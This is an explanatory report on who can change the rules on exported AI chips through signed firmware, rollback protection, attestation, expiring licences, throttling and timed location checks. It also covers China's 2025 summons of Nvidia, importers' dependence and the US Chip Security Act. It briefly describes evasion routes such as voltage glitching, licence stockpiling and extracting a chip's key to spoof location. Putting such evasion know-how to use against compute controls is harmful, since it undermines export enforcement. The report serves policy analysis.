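# Who can change the rules on exported AI chips: the power of chip designers and their home states over remote updates

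## How the rules on an AI chip can change after it is sold

An AI chip is a processor designed for the vast amount of arithmetic needed to train and run artificial intelligence systems. A few companies, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, design the most capable ones, and data centres around the world buy them. Each chip has its own low-level software, and its designer can keep issuing new versions for years after the sale. Most new versions fix faults or add features, but one could also change what the chip reports about itself, what work it can be used for, or whether it runs at all.

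This matters most when chips are exported. The chip designer is subject to the law of its home state, but the chips are in another country, the importing state, where a company or public body (the operator) owns or runs them. An update that alters what a chip reports, permits or blocks is a rule change. A government whose data centres depend on foreign chips has reason to ask who can make such a change and whether its own operators could refuse it. Much of the answer depends on how a chip determines which software it will run.

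### Signed firmware

NIST, the US standards agency, describes firmware as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in memory when the power goes off. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the chips that do most AI work. On Nvidia's GPUs, small processors run the firmware, and one of them has access to everything in the chip, including the memory controllers, according to a description quoted in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025).

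Designers protect firmware with digital signatures. The designer keeps a secret number, the signing key, and gives the chip a way to check the matching public key. To approve a release, the designer computes a hash of the file, which is a short value that changes greatly if even one bit of the file changes, and uses the signing key to turn the hash into a signature. The chip recomputes the hash, uses the public key to check the signature against it, and rejects the file if the check fails. The public key cannot be used to make a signature.

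Secure boot applies this check every time the chip starts. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025), a company white paper. An update, call it version 7, would travel roughly like this:

1. The designer finishes version 7, signs it and publishes it.
2. The operator's technicians download the files and send them to the servers. They need not touch the machines, because servers normally have a small management computer with its own network connection, through which staff can update firmware from a distance.
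3. The server checks the signature before it stores anything. Nvidia's DGX H100 and H200 systems refuse to write unsigned firmware at this stage.
4. At the next restart a security processor inside the GPU wakes first and runs code that nobody can alter after manufacture. On Hopper and Blackwell, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the driver on the host computer then passes it the memory address of the first piece of GPU firmware, along with a hash, a signature and a public key. The security processor checks these and starts that piece, which in turn checks and starts the main firmware.
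5. The chip is now running version 7, with whatever new rules it contains.

An operator could try to get past the fourth step by signing its own firmware and supplying its own public key. Nvidia prevents this on its BlueField network processors by storing a hash of the genuine public key in the chip's fuses, so a substitute key fails the comparison. Physical attacks are still possible. Petrie and Aarne describe one that disturbs the voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, which can make an unprotected device accept bad firmware. Doing that reliably to thousands of chips would probably be much harder.

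With secure boot alone, an operator could easily escape a new rule by reinstalling old firmware, which also carries a valid signature. Rollback protection prevents this. The chip stores a minimum version number that can only increase, and it rejects any firmware below that number. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists this as a critical component of any regulation that works through firmware and changes over time. One-way updates already exist. According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, operators who use the company's Secure AI features with Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later have no supported way to return to 1.7.1 or earlier.

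Rollback protection stops a chip from returning to an older version, but it doesn't force the chip to update. A chip that has never received version 7 will keep accepting version 6 for as long as it works.

An outsider can check which firmware version a chip runs by requesting an attestation report. The chip collects facts about itself, such as its identity and firmware version, and signs them with its private key. The designer keeps a record of each chip's public key, so the recipient can tell a genuine report from a forged one. Nertney and Mandakolathur present this mainly as a protection for customers, who can confirm that the hardware is what the vendor claims before they trust it with their data. A regulator could use the same report to see which operators have installed a new rule.

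### Observing, restricting and disabling

Public argument about these mechanisms tends to treat different powers as one. Nvidia's August 2025 blog post against built-in controls, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, groups a hidden way into the chip (a backdoor) with a way to stop it and a way to watch it. These powers are worth considering separately because an importing state might tolerate one and refuse another.

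Observing a chip means learning something about it, such as roughly where it is, what firmware it runs or how much computation it has done. The chip keeps working whatever the result. Restricting a chip lets it keep working within limits, perhaps more slowly or only in small clusters, while disabling it stops it from working at all.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, similarly sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how close each is to use. Ansari rates checking a chip's location by timing its replies to distant servers as near-term, while off-switches in the hardware still need research and development. The categories overlap even in this careful taxonomy. Ansari classes a licence that slows or halts the chip when it expires as verification, though it could also count as enforcement.

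In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated an Nvidia A100 and found that they could slow it by varying amounts while it ran. Cutting a single memory resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80% on some AI workloads. The mechanism was meant to restrain a misbehaving AI model, but it would also work against a foreign operator. When throttling is severe, there is little difference between restricting a chip and disabling it. Ansari describes a scheme from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, in which GPUs fall to 1% of their performance when a licence expires, so 10,000 chips would do the work of 100.

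Observation can also be used to exercise the other powers. For example, a location check becomes an off-switch if the firmware stops the chip whenever it cannot confirm the chip's location. The same signing key can approve the check and the shutdown, even if the operator agreed only to the check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats the designer's usual authority to sign updates as a problem for any scheme in which states do not trust the designer, and suggests that such a scheme would need a secure way to revoke the key.

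### Installing an update from a distance

A designer or its home state has four main ways to change the rules on a chip abroad. The most obvious is to install new firmware remotely. Under NIST's firmware guidelines, as summarised by TechTarget, the manufacturer authenticates an update and the device's owner authorises it. Where equipment follows that division, the operator can decline the update or cut the network connection.

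An operator who declines a firmware update can miss out on useful features, because designers bundle them with other changes. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* say that one of its confidential computing modes, which shield a customer's data from whoever runs the server, needs at least firmware 1.8.0 on H100 and H200 chips. An operator who wants that mode has to accept everything else in the release, and Nvidia does not support going back to an earlier version after installing 1.8.0.

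### The expiring licence

A designer could try to stop a chip by sending it a command, but the operator controls what reaches the chip and can block the command. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires. The chip works while its licence is valid, and stops or slows down if the licensing authority does not renew it.

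Two reports developed the idea in January 2024, one from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and one from RAND. Later that year, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) worked out the simplest version that a firmware update might deliver, called offline licensing. A regulator signs each licence, a small file whose three main entries are the chip it is for, a serial number, and the number of clock cycles it allows. At start-up the chip checks for a licence that is made out to it, has a valid signature, and carries a higher serial number than any it has used before. It then adds the allowed cycles to a meter, counts down as it runs, and halts at zero. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, or just under eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

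On its own this design can stop a chip but cannot make anyone update it. Petrie and Aarne add the missing piece, a minimum firmware version written into each licence. The chip then runs only while two conditions hold:

- its current licence has not expired, and
- its firmware version is at least the minimum in that licence.

Suppose licences last 90 days and an operator running version 6 loads one on 1 March. On 2 March the designer releases version 7, which contains a restriction the operator dislikes, and every new licence now requires version 7 or later. The operator stays on version 6, and the chip keeps working until the licence expires on 30 May. It then stops, because no new licence will work on version 6. Refusing the update can keep the chip running without the restriction for at most 90 days, and would have done so for only 30 if version 7 had come out on day 60 of the licence.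 If the operator then installs version 7, rollback protection can prevent a return to version 6.

The 90-day limit assumes that the operator has no spare licences. Three unused ones from before the change would add another 270 days. To counter such stockpiling, Petrie's 2024 design has the regulator ask for attestation that the old licences are spent before it issues more. Petrie's later design, described in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), prevents stockpiling altogether. Thousands of small circuits across the chip each generate a random number, and a licence works only as the reply to that number, so nobody can collect replies in advance. This design needs new chip hardware. If a licence counts cycles, an operator could also quietly save up running time by leaving the chip idle. A secure clock on the chip would prevent this.

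Licence length is a compromise. Short licences bring in new rules quickly, but they give the operator more work and less leeway when something goes wrong.

Keeping chips off every outside network, known as an air gap, prevents remote installation but does not stop licences from expiring. The operator still needs new signed licences, which are files that can arrive by any channel. In the 2024 design, the operator of an air-gapped site collects the chips' identity numbers, sends them to the regulator, by email if necessary, and carries the licences back in. Petrie's later paper allows for physically moving storage devices in emergencies. Petrie and Aarne also suggest data diodes, links that pass data in only one direction, so that licences can enter a secure site and nothing can leave it.

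The licence key matters as much as the firmware key. *Resourced Authority* (2026) argues, about a related licensing scheme, that whoever holds the licence key is the governing authority. Petrie's 2024 design gives this key to a regulator and deliberately keeps licensing decisions away from chip companies. But the regulator's public key is stored in the chip's firmware, which the designer signs, so the designer could ship an update that replaces one licensing authority with another. The 2025 design avoids this by wiring the public key permanently into the circuit.

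An operator can avoid licensing firmware by declining the update that introduces it or by not buying chips that come with it. Once the firmware is on the chip, the operator can refuse each new rule and keep using the chip only until the current licence ends.

### Withheld support and new conditions of sale

The two remaining routes need no special mechanism in the chip. A designer can withhold patches, repairs or technical help from operators who reject a rule change. Petrie proposed in 2024 that owners might have to install licensing firmware to keep their warranty. If an operator refuses, its chips keep working as before, but it cannot write its own firmware fixes or hire someone else to, because secure boot accepts only the designer's. Hopper firmware 1.6.0, for example, had a fault that could make a GPU drop off its connection during start-up in a particular security mode, and Nvidia's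 remedy was to use version 1.7.0. An operator without support keeps such faults, along with any security holes that researchers or attackers find later, so the harm from refusing starts near zero and grows.

The last route is to make future chip purchases depend on installing the update. For chips already abroad, where there may be no law to compel an update, Petrie suggested making it a condition of the "presumption of approval" that some buyers enjoy when they apply for more chips to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control office. A designer could write a similar condition into a sales contract or partnership. The operator can again refuse and keep its existing chips, but it would give up future supply, which matters more as those chips become outdated. Using figures from the research group Epoch AI, Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that an older generation of chips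 stops being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation launches. The old chips should last longer for more ordinary work, and an operator that can buy from another designer loses less.

New hardware would also arrive through new purchases. The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues describe in a report for ARIA, a British government research funder. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, openly auditable processor that sees the data going in and out. That processor could check claims about how the operator uses the chip, or enforce rules that can be changed later. For example, it might require new firmware every three months and block the chip if the firmware isn't updated. The power to approve rule changes could lie with anyone from the chip's owner to a group of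 states. FlexHEG is still a proposal, and in April 2026 Ansari placed it among the mechanisms that need research and development. Its proponents expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be.

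## The objections of China and other importing states

Of these routes, only flexHEG gives an importing state a formal say in the rules its operators' chips will follow. In July 2025 China officially complained to Nvidia about hidden functions in its chips, and it has since limited purchases of them. Other importers, including some close partners of the United States, worry instead that Washington can change the terms on which they get AI technology, which it could do even if no chip had hidden functions.

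### The summons of 31 July 2025

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip that the company had designed for China to comply with US export limits. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's public statement. As grounds for the summons, the CAC said that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to include "tracking and location" features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. The CAC told Nvidia to explain the risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20 and to submit supporting materials.

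In that statement, the regulator did not name an expert, describe a test, or identify any function that had been found in an H20. Some lawmakers want such functions in future chips, but that is not evidence about chips already on sale. If the technology is mature, Nvidia could build it in, but the CAC did not show that Nvidia had done so. The claim of maturity also seems overstated for "remote shutdown", since Ansari's survey still listed hardware off-switches as being in research and development nine months later.

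Still, Beijing had some reason to read the American debate as it did. In its AI Action Plan, published the week before the summons, the White House asked officials to explore using "new and existing location verification features" to make sure that advanced chips are not in countries of concern. Since the plan referred to existing features, a regulator could fairly ask the manufacturer which ones already existed.

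Chinese security officials also raised the subject before the summons. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security warned on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, that foreign manufacturers might have put backdoors in chips, devices and software, which they could use to turn on microphones and cameras or to collect data and send it back. The ministry suggested domestic chips and operating systems for the most confidential positions. It also recommended regular updates and a patching strategy. This is sound advice, but it is awkward for an importer because patches that close security holes can come through the same channel as a rule change.

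Accounts of the summons differ on how firmly the CAC accused Nvidia. *CX Briefing* (2025), from the Chinese business magazine Caixin, reported that the regulator had asserted the H20 has a backdoor vulnerability because of its built-in tracking and shutdown technologies. The official English report, Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), is milder and refers to risks that unnamed people have alleged. In the Geopolitechs translation, the CAC never states outright that the H20 contains a backdoor, but it more or less assumes so by demanding that Nvidia explain the risks from backdoors. Nvidia replied the same day that its chips have no backdoors.

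The CAC cited three laws, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Geopolitechs identifies the relevant articles, which let officials who find a significant risk summon a company and require it to fix the problem. Chinese law does not normally treat such a summons as a penalty. If a company refuses to fix a flaw in its product, the Cybersecurity Law allows a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, a trivial sum for Nvidia, and up to 100,000 yuan more for the managers responsible.

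A cybersecurity review could do the company more serious harm, but this was a separate procedure that the CAC had not opened at the time of the summons. The CAC had already reviewed the US memory-chip maker Micron, announcing the review on 31 March 2023 and ruling on 21 May that Micron had failed. Some operators of "critical information infrastructure", a category made up mainly of government agencies and state-owned enterprises, then had to remove Micron's products from their supply chains. Private companies outside the category also grew wary, and Micron's revenue in China suffered.

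Washington had banned H20 sales to China in April 2025 and lifted the ban in July, the month of the summons. In the week of the summons, Reuters revealed that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets from its manufacturer, TSMC, according to *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*, a report by the Chinese service of the German broadcaster DW. The CAC thus raised its concern just as a large new supply was on its way. That could mean it wanted to stop the sales for other reasons, but a regulator with a real concern would also have had to speak then, before the chips were installed.

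### State media and the limits on buying

State media took up the case at once. A commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" appeared on a social media account of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. InnovationAus' *Nvidia must provide ‘security proofs’ to regain trust* recounts that the commentary called for "convincing security proofs" and argued that foreign companies must treat security as a basic requirement. News organisations around the world reported this as the position of the *People's Daily*, but David Bandurski of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, pointed out that the newspaper never printed it. A young commentary editor, Meng Fanzhe, had posted it on WeChat with a chatty video. Bandurski reads it as an attack-dog tactic, meant to spread widely and make Nvidia uncomfortable, and distinguishes it from the formal commentaries in which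 the leadership sets out its views.

Ten days after the summons, Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, also said that the H20 was not environmentally friendly, advanced or safe, and that consumers could choose not to buy it. Reuters reported the remarks in *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025). The complaints about the environment and the chip's capability are unrelated to who controls it.

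China then imposed restrictions, mostly through unpublished instructions. Global Trade Alert (2025), a database of trade measures, lists reports that the government discouraged the use of certain foreign AI chips in August 2025 and banned them from state-funded data centres in November. Between those months, the CAC told companies including Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, an Nvidia workstation chip that can also do AI work, and to cancel their orders. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Chinascope notes that when reporters asked about the instruction, a foreign ministry spokesman did not confirm it and said only that China opposes discriminatory practices and is willing to talk. In May 2026, China reportedly extended the limits to a gaming chip, the RTX 5090D V2.

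The H200 was a harder test of Chinese policy because it is much stronger than the H20. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, US officials had licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, but the records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) list them as approved, not shipped. The obstacle was largely on the Chinese side. Beijing had reportedly restricted H200 purchases in January, and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in May that the company had yet to earn anything from the chip in China.

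In July 2026 Chinese officials relented a little, telling Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, if they explained how many they needed and why. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) attributes the earlier delay to concerns about cybersecurity and fears that American chips would hold back China's own chip industry. Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) reports that buyers also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do. It cites analysts who described the change as a temporary way to ease a shortage while domestic chipmakers catch up.

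The first deliveries came in August, under case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company was understood to have a US-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. By November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips, and around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that Kress, who was briefly interim chief executive, gave no reason.

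Beijing's most recent official statements are about access to American chips and do not mention backdoors. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that covers remote access to advanced chips and requires licences to ship them to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. The next day Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, called the restrictions typical "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction means that a state applies its own law to people and companies outside its territory. Guo also objected that the United States was interfering in normal trade between China and other countries.

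The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures to protect China's "national sovereignty, security and development interests" but also called for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (2026) notes that both ministries spoke days before Xi Jinping was due to host Trump at a summit in Shenzhen, with a trade truce set to end in January.

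A government can consistently call a foreign chip unsafe and protest limits on its supply, because it can need the chips badly and still resent the hold that this gives another government. The charge of long-arm jurisdiction would apply more strongly to a rule change than to export licensing, because licensing stops goods at the American border while a rule change alters equipment that a foreign company already owns.

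### Security, domestic industry or bargaining

Sceptics suspect that the security complaint was a pretext for protecting Chinese chipmakers or gaining leverage in trade talks. There is some evidence for both readings.

The evidence that China was bargaining is strongest for the summer and autumn of 2025. The CAC issued a summons, which is easy to drop, and held back the far more damaging review as a threat. In mid-September, in the same week as US-Chinese trade talks in Madrid, another regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law. AP's *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says* (2025) describes the finding as a single sentence that did not mention punishment. ChannelNews' *Nvidia’s Compliant Chip Blacklisted in Technology Sovereignty Push* quotes the Chinese trade representative Li Chenggang, who told reporters at the talks that the United States could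 not ask China to look after American concerns while it kept suppressing Chinese companies. Some market analysts said at the time that Beijing simply wanted better terms.

Bargaining explains less of China's later behavior. If Beijing had wanted only to win access to better chips, it should have welcomed the H200, but it restricted purchases within weeks. Holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington still withheld, might explain the restrictions, but not why officials asked each buyer to justify not buying a Chinese product.

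Asking why a buyer didn't want Huawei chips makes sense if the aim was to protect domestic industry. An official worried about sabotage would want to know where a chip would go, what data it would handle and how the site connected to outside networks. Restrictions also loosened when computing power ran short, without any announcement that the chips had become safer. *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (Gordon, 2025) similarly links the September instructions to a push for home-grown AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon.

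Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given Beijing a motive to object to the H20 by publicly calling it a fourth-rank product and arguing that selling it could slow Huawei's growth in China. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the chip rose sharply after that. China's commerce ministry also denied that Washington had lifted the ban at China's request.

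A wish to protect domestic chipmakers explains the rule that most H200s must stay outside the mainland better than fear of a shutdown does. A Chinese company that runs H200s in Southeast Asia is at least as exposed to an American off-switch as one that runs them in Beijing. The rule leaves more of the mainland market to domestic suppliers, though it also keeps possible tracking devices off mainland networks.

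Other facts fit a real security concern. The November 2025 ban covered state-funded data centres, where a leak or stoppage could do the government the most harm, while private companies later received some H200s. The Micron case had followed a similar pattern. But a government that only wanted to help its chipmakers would also start with the data centres it funds.

Fear of an American backdoor did not stop at least one Chinese buyer. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026) describes procurement records showing that a university with deep ties to the military bought H200s in October 2026. Such a buyer should fear a backdoor most. It may have judged the risk small, or it may have planned to keep the chips off outside networks so that nobody could install anything on them remotely.

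Protection of domestic industry explains more of China's conduct since late 2025 than either bargaining or a belief that Nvidia's current chips contain backdoors. But protection also has a security motive, because a government that does not want a rival to control its computing power has reason to build up its own chipmakers. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* describes Beijing as wary of US control over its supply of high-end chips. An independent audit that found no backdoors in the H20 would answer the CAC's question about the chip, but it would probably not reopen the Chinese market. Proof that China had mixed motives would not settle whether its complaint has merit, since a government with no chip industry to protect could ask Nvidia the same question.

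### Dependence without a backdoor

Many governments are in roughly that position. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced AI systems, according to the Center for a New American Security. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites the Center's figures and examines what countries without leading AI developers can do about their dependence. About 70% of the national AI projects that the Center tracked have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Building a data centre at home mostly moves the dependence from American cloud services to American hardware.

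The details vary by country:

- The United Arab Emirates secured a framework with Washington for an AI campus of five gigawatts, and in return accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Saudi Arabia's state AI company, HUMAIN, has followed the same approach.
- The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each. That is up to half a million chips, all of them imported.
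- India puts more weight on using AI in its own languages than on matching the leaders. It relies on foreign chips and capital, and in 2026 it gained a supercomputer with American chips and Emirati financing.

Even without a secret function in the chips, these governments face the risk that the United States will openly change the terms, as it has done repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a framework that gave 18 close allies preferential access to chips, nearly shut out countries under arms embargoes, and capped imports of computing power for everyone else. Some allies were in the capped group and objected. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it. A licence requirement for five named countries followed in November 2026. Washington's stated reason was the risk that companies would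 divert chips from those countries to China, so a Malaysian or Brazilian operator can face new conditions even if it has broken no rule.

Europe's clearest official complaint was about software. In June 2026 a US export order led the AI developer Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The French president said publicly that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

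Chips are safer than hosted models in one respect, because a chip already in a Paris data centre keeps working even if Washington blocks the next shipment. A foreign company can cut off access to a model that runs on its servers. Woodward and Rogoyski make a similar distinction between a service that someone else operates and an object that a country can control itself. An expiring licence would remove much of the chip's advantage. The operator would still own the chip, but would need someone else's permission to keep using it, as it does with a hosted model.

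Woodward and Rogoyski propose that dependent states negotiate guarantees of access with the producing governments, alone or in coalitions. Their model is the kind of assurance that countries already seek for energy and defence supplies. A guarantee would include:

- published criteria for when the producing state may restrict access
- consultation before it does so
- exemptions for allies
- remedies if it breaks the agreement
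- fallback purchase rights.

The proposal is mainly about AI models, but most of it also applies to installed chips. For example, the criteria could limit which rule changes a home state may request, and consultation could mean notice before the designer releases the firmware.

The guarantee has to come from the home state, because a designer cannot keep a contract that its own government has ordered it to break. In June 2026 the affected customers generally had no contractual remedy, and the supplier could not restore their access on its own.

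It is less clear whether anyone would trust such a guarantee, and the same article gives the best reason for doubt. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its satellite navigation system, GPS. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe then built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia restored its GLONASS network and China created BeiDou, and the three projects together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that assurances of this kind are never fully credible. If so, a negotiated guarantee can make sudden restrictions rarer and more damaging to the home state, but importers will still want a fallback.

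They therefore advise using at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and keeping some capacity at home. With chips, this might mean buying from both Nvidia and Huawei. That would spread the risk, but the importer would then depend on two home states, and Beijing could use the same powers over Huawei that it fears Washington will use over Nvidia. Some partners may not have this option, since the Emirati deal limits cooperation with China.

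Importers can also point out that they want something close to what the United States seeks for its own national security bodies. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs those bodies to draw on AI models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control over the systems they use for their missions.

### Five distinct fears

China and the other importers base their objections on five fears. Each can arise without the others, and a measure that removes one may not remove the rest.

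- *Surveillance.* Someone abroad learns where a chip is or what it is doing, perhaps without the operator noticing. This is the CAC's "tracking and location" charge.
- *Selective restriction.* A rule change slows the chips or limits their use for some countries or customers and spares others. A home state could then offer relief in exchange for unrelated concessions, such as less cooperation with a rival.
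- *Shutdown.* The chips stop working, or nearly so. The CAC had a hidden "remote shutdown" in mind, but an expiring licence that everyone knows about could do the same thing, so a truthful denial of backdoors would not remove this fear.
- *Loss of support.* The designer stops maintaining the chips, which takes neither a rule change nor a hidden function.
- *Sudden changes of terms.* The home state alters who may buy chips, or on what conditions, with little notice. It needs no access to the installed chips, and the countries most exposed are those that have planned their data centres around continued supply.

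## The case of US lawmakers for location verification

Members of Congress worry that the US government loses track of a chip soon after it leaves the country. They propose location verification, meaning any method of checking roughly where a chip is. The main bill is the Chip Security Act, and in early December 2026 Congress was close to adding it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for more than half a century.

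### Smuggled chips and paper controls

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in September 2026, treats diversion to China as indisputable but its exact volume as unknown. The available figures come from particular cases and networks:

- C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through university purchases and through Southeast Asia. It also mapped the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer already under US scrutiny.
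- In March 2026 an indictment accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).
- Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from the manufacturer TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from a Washington think tank.
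- The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly trained a model on tens of thousands of restricted chips, a report that Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* mentions while opposing the bill.

These figures measure different things, and some rest on allegations, so they can't be added together. The Huawei case involves the most chips, but it's weak evidence for location verification. When TSMC makes chips to order for a front company, the real designer chooses the firmware, and Huawei would be unlikely to choose firmware that reports a chip's location to the US government.

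An exporter of restricted chips needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the application names where the chips will go and who will use them. After delivery, the government has to rely largely on company records and occasional inspections, which a smuggler can defeat with a shell company and false papers. Supporters of location verification want evidence from the chip itself, or at least from someone who has recently seen it. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's own account, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, argued that the United States should export advanced chips only if it can be confident that the Chinese military won't get them.

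Lawmakers also argue that location verification would help importers. If Washington could confirm that chips stay in Malaysia, for example, it would have less reason to restrict sales there. The House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, as introduced in May 2025, lists "streamlined and larger shipments" to more partners among the expected benefits. This should interest the five countries that came under the new licence requirement in November 2026.

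However, the bill doesn't guarantee those shipments. It only requires the Secretary of Commerce to include any recommendations for looser controls in a yearly report. In its cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to deny more licences if the bill passes. Exports could still rise if companies applied for many more licences, but importers can't count on that.

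### How a reply's travel time limits distance

Most proposals for locating an AI chip time a message to the chip and back. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its reply, as it would an attestation report, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Satellite positioning is a poor alternative because the signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and an operator could fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

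No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most about 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. If the landmark is in Singapore, roughly 2,200 km from the nearest point of the Chinese mainland, a 10-millisecond reply rules the mainland out. Radio links can be faster than fibre, so a cautious regulator might assume the speed of light in a vacuum. The limit would then be about 1,500 km, which still excludes the mainland.

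The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign. A smuggler who has moved the chip to Shenzhen can't make it look nearer by relaying the challenge through a computer in Singapore, because the extra trip takes time. The smuggler would have to extract the chip's private key so that the Singapore computer could answer in the chip's place.

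A slow reply is harder to interpret. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 4,000 km, a range that includes much of China as well as Singapore itself. The chip could be in Shenzhen, or in the next building on a congested network. The test can therefore clear a chip when the reply is fast, but it can't prove smuggling when the reply is slow. Clearing a chip is also harder near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so even a landmark in the same city would have to receive the reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China.

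Some chips can't reply at all, such as those in storage in Hong Kong, because a chip in a box doesn't answer a server.

CSET compared the available methods by whether an outsider can verify the result, how accurate and secure they are, and how often a regulator can repeat them. It prefers a central system of timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Inspections alone would cost more and become harder to sustain as the number of chips grows. CSET judged mailing in chips or inspecting them by video to be less robust.

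CSET cautiously favours the combined system. It concludes that the system would generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but warns of significant shortcomings that limit its net value and have received too little attention. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), was less guarded. It estimated that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That sum now appears to cover only the easier part of the work, because someone also has to visit the sites that fail the check.

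Importers also have reason to care who runs the system. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. That would keep the data from the chip designer, but a US agency would still choose who holds it.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025. A draft substitute from July 2025 rewrote much of it, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical blog post by a supporter of stricter rules, quotes the main clauses of that version. The versions differ most in how quickly the duties begin and how far the Secretary of Commerce must go later.

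| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | Committee version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement applies | within 180 days | within one year | within one year |
| What the mechanism must do | verify location | verify location | reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
| What triggers a report | credible information about a wrong place, a wrong user or tampering | the same | failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including cases of tampering |
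| Study of further mechanisms due | within one year | within two years | within two years |
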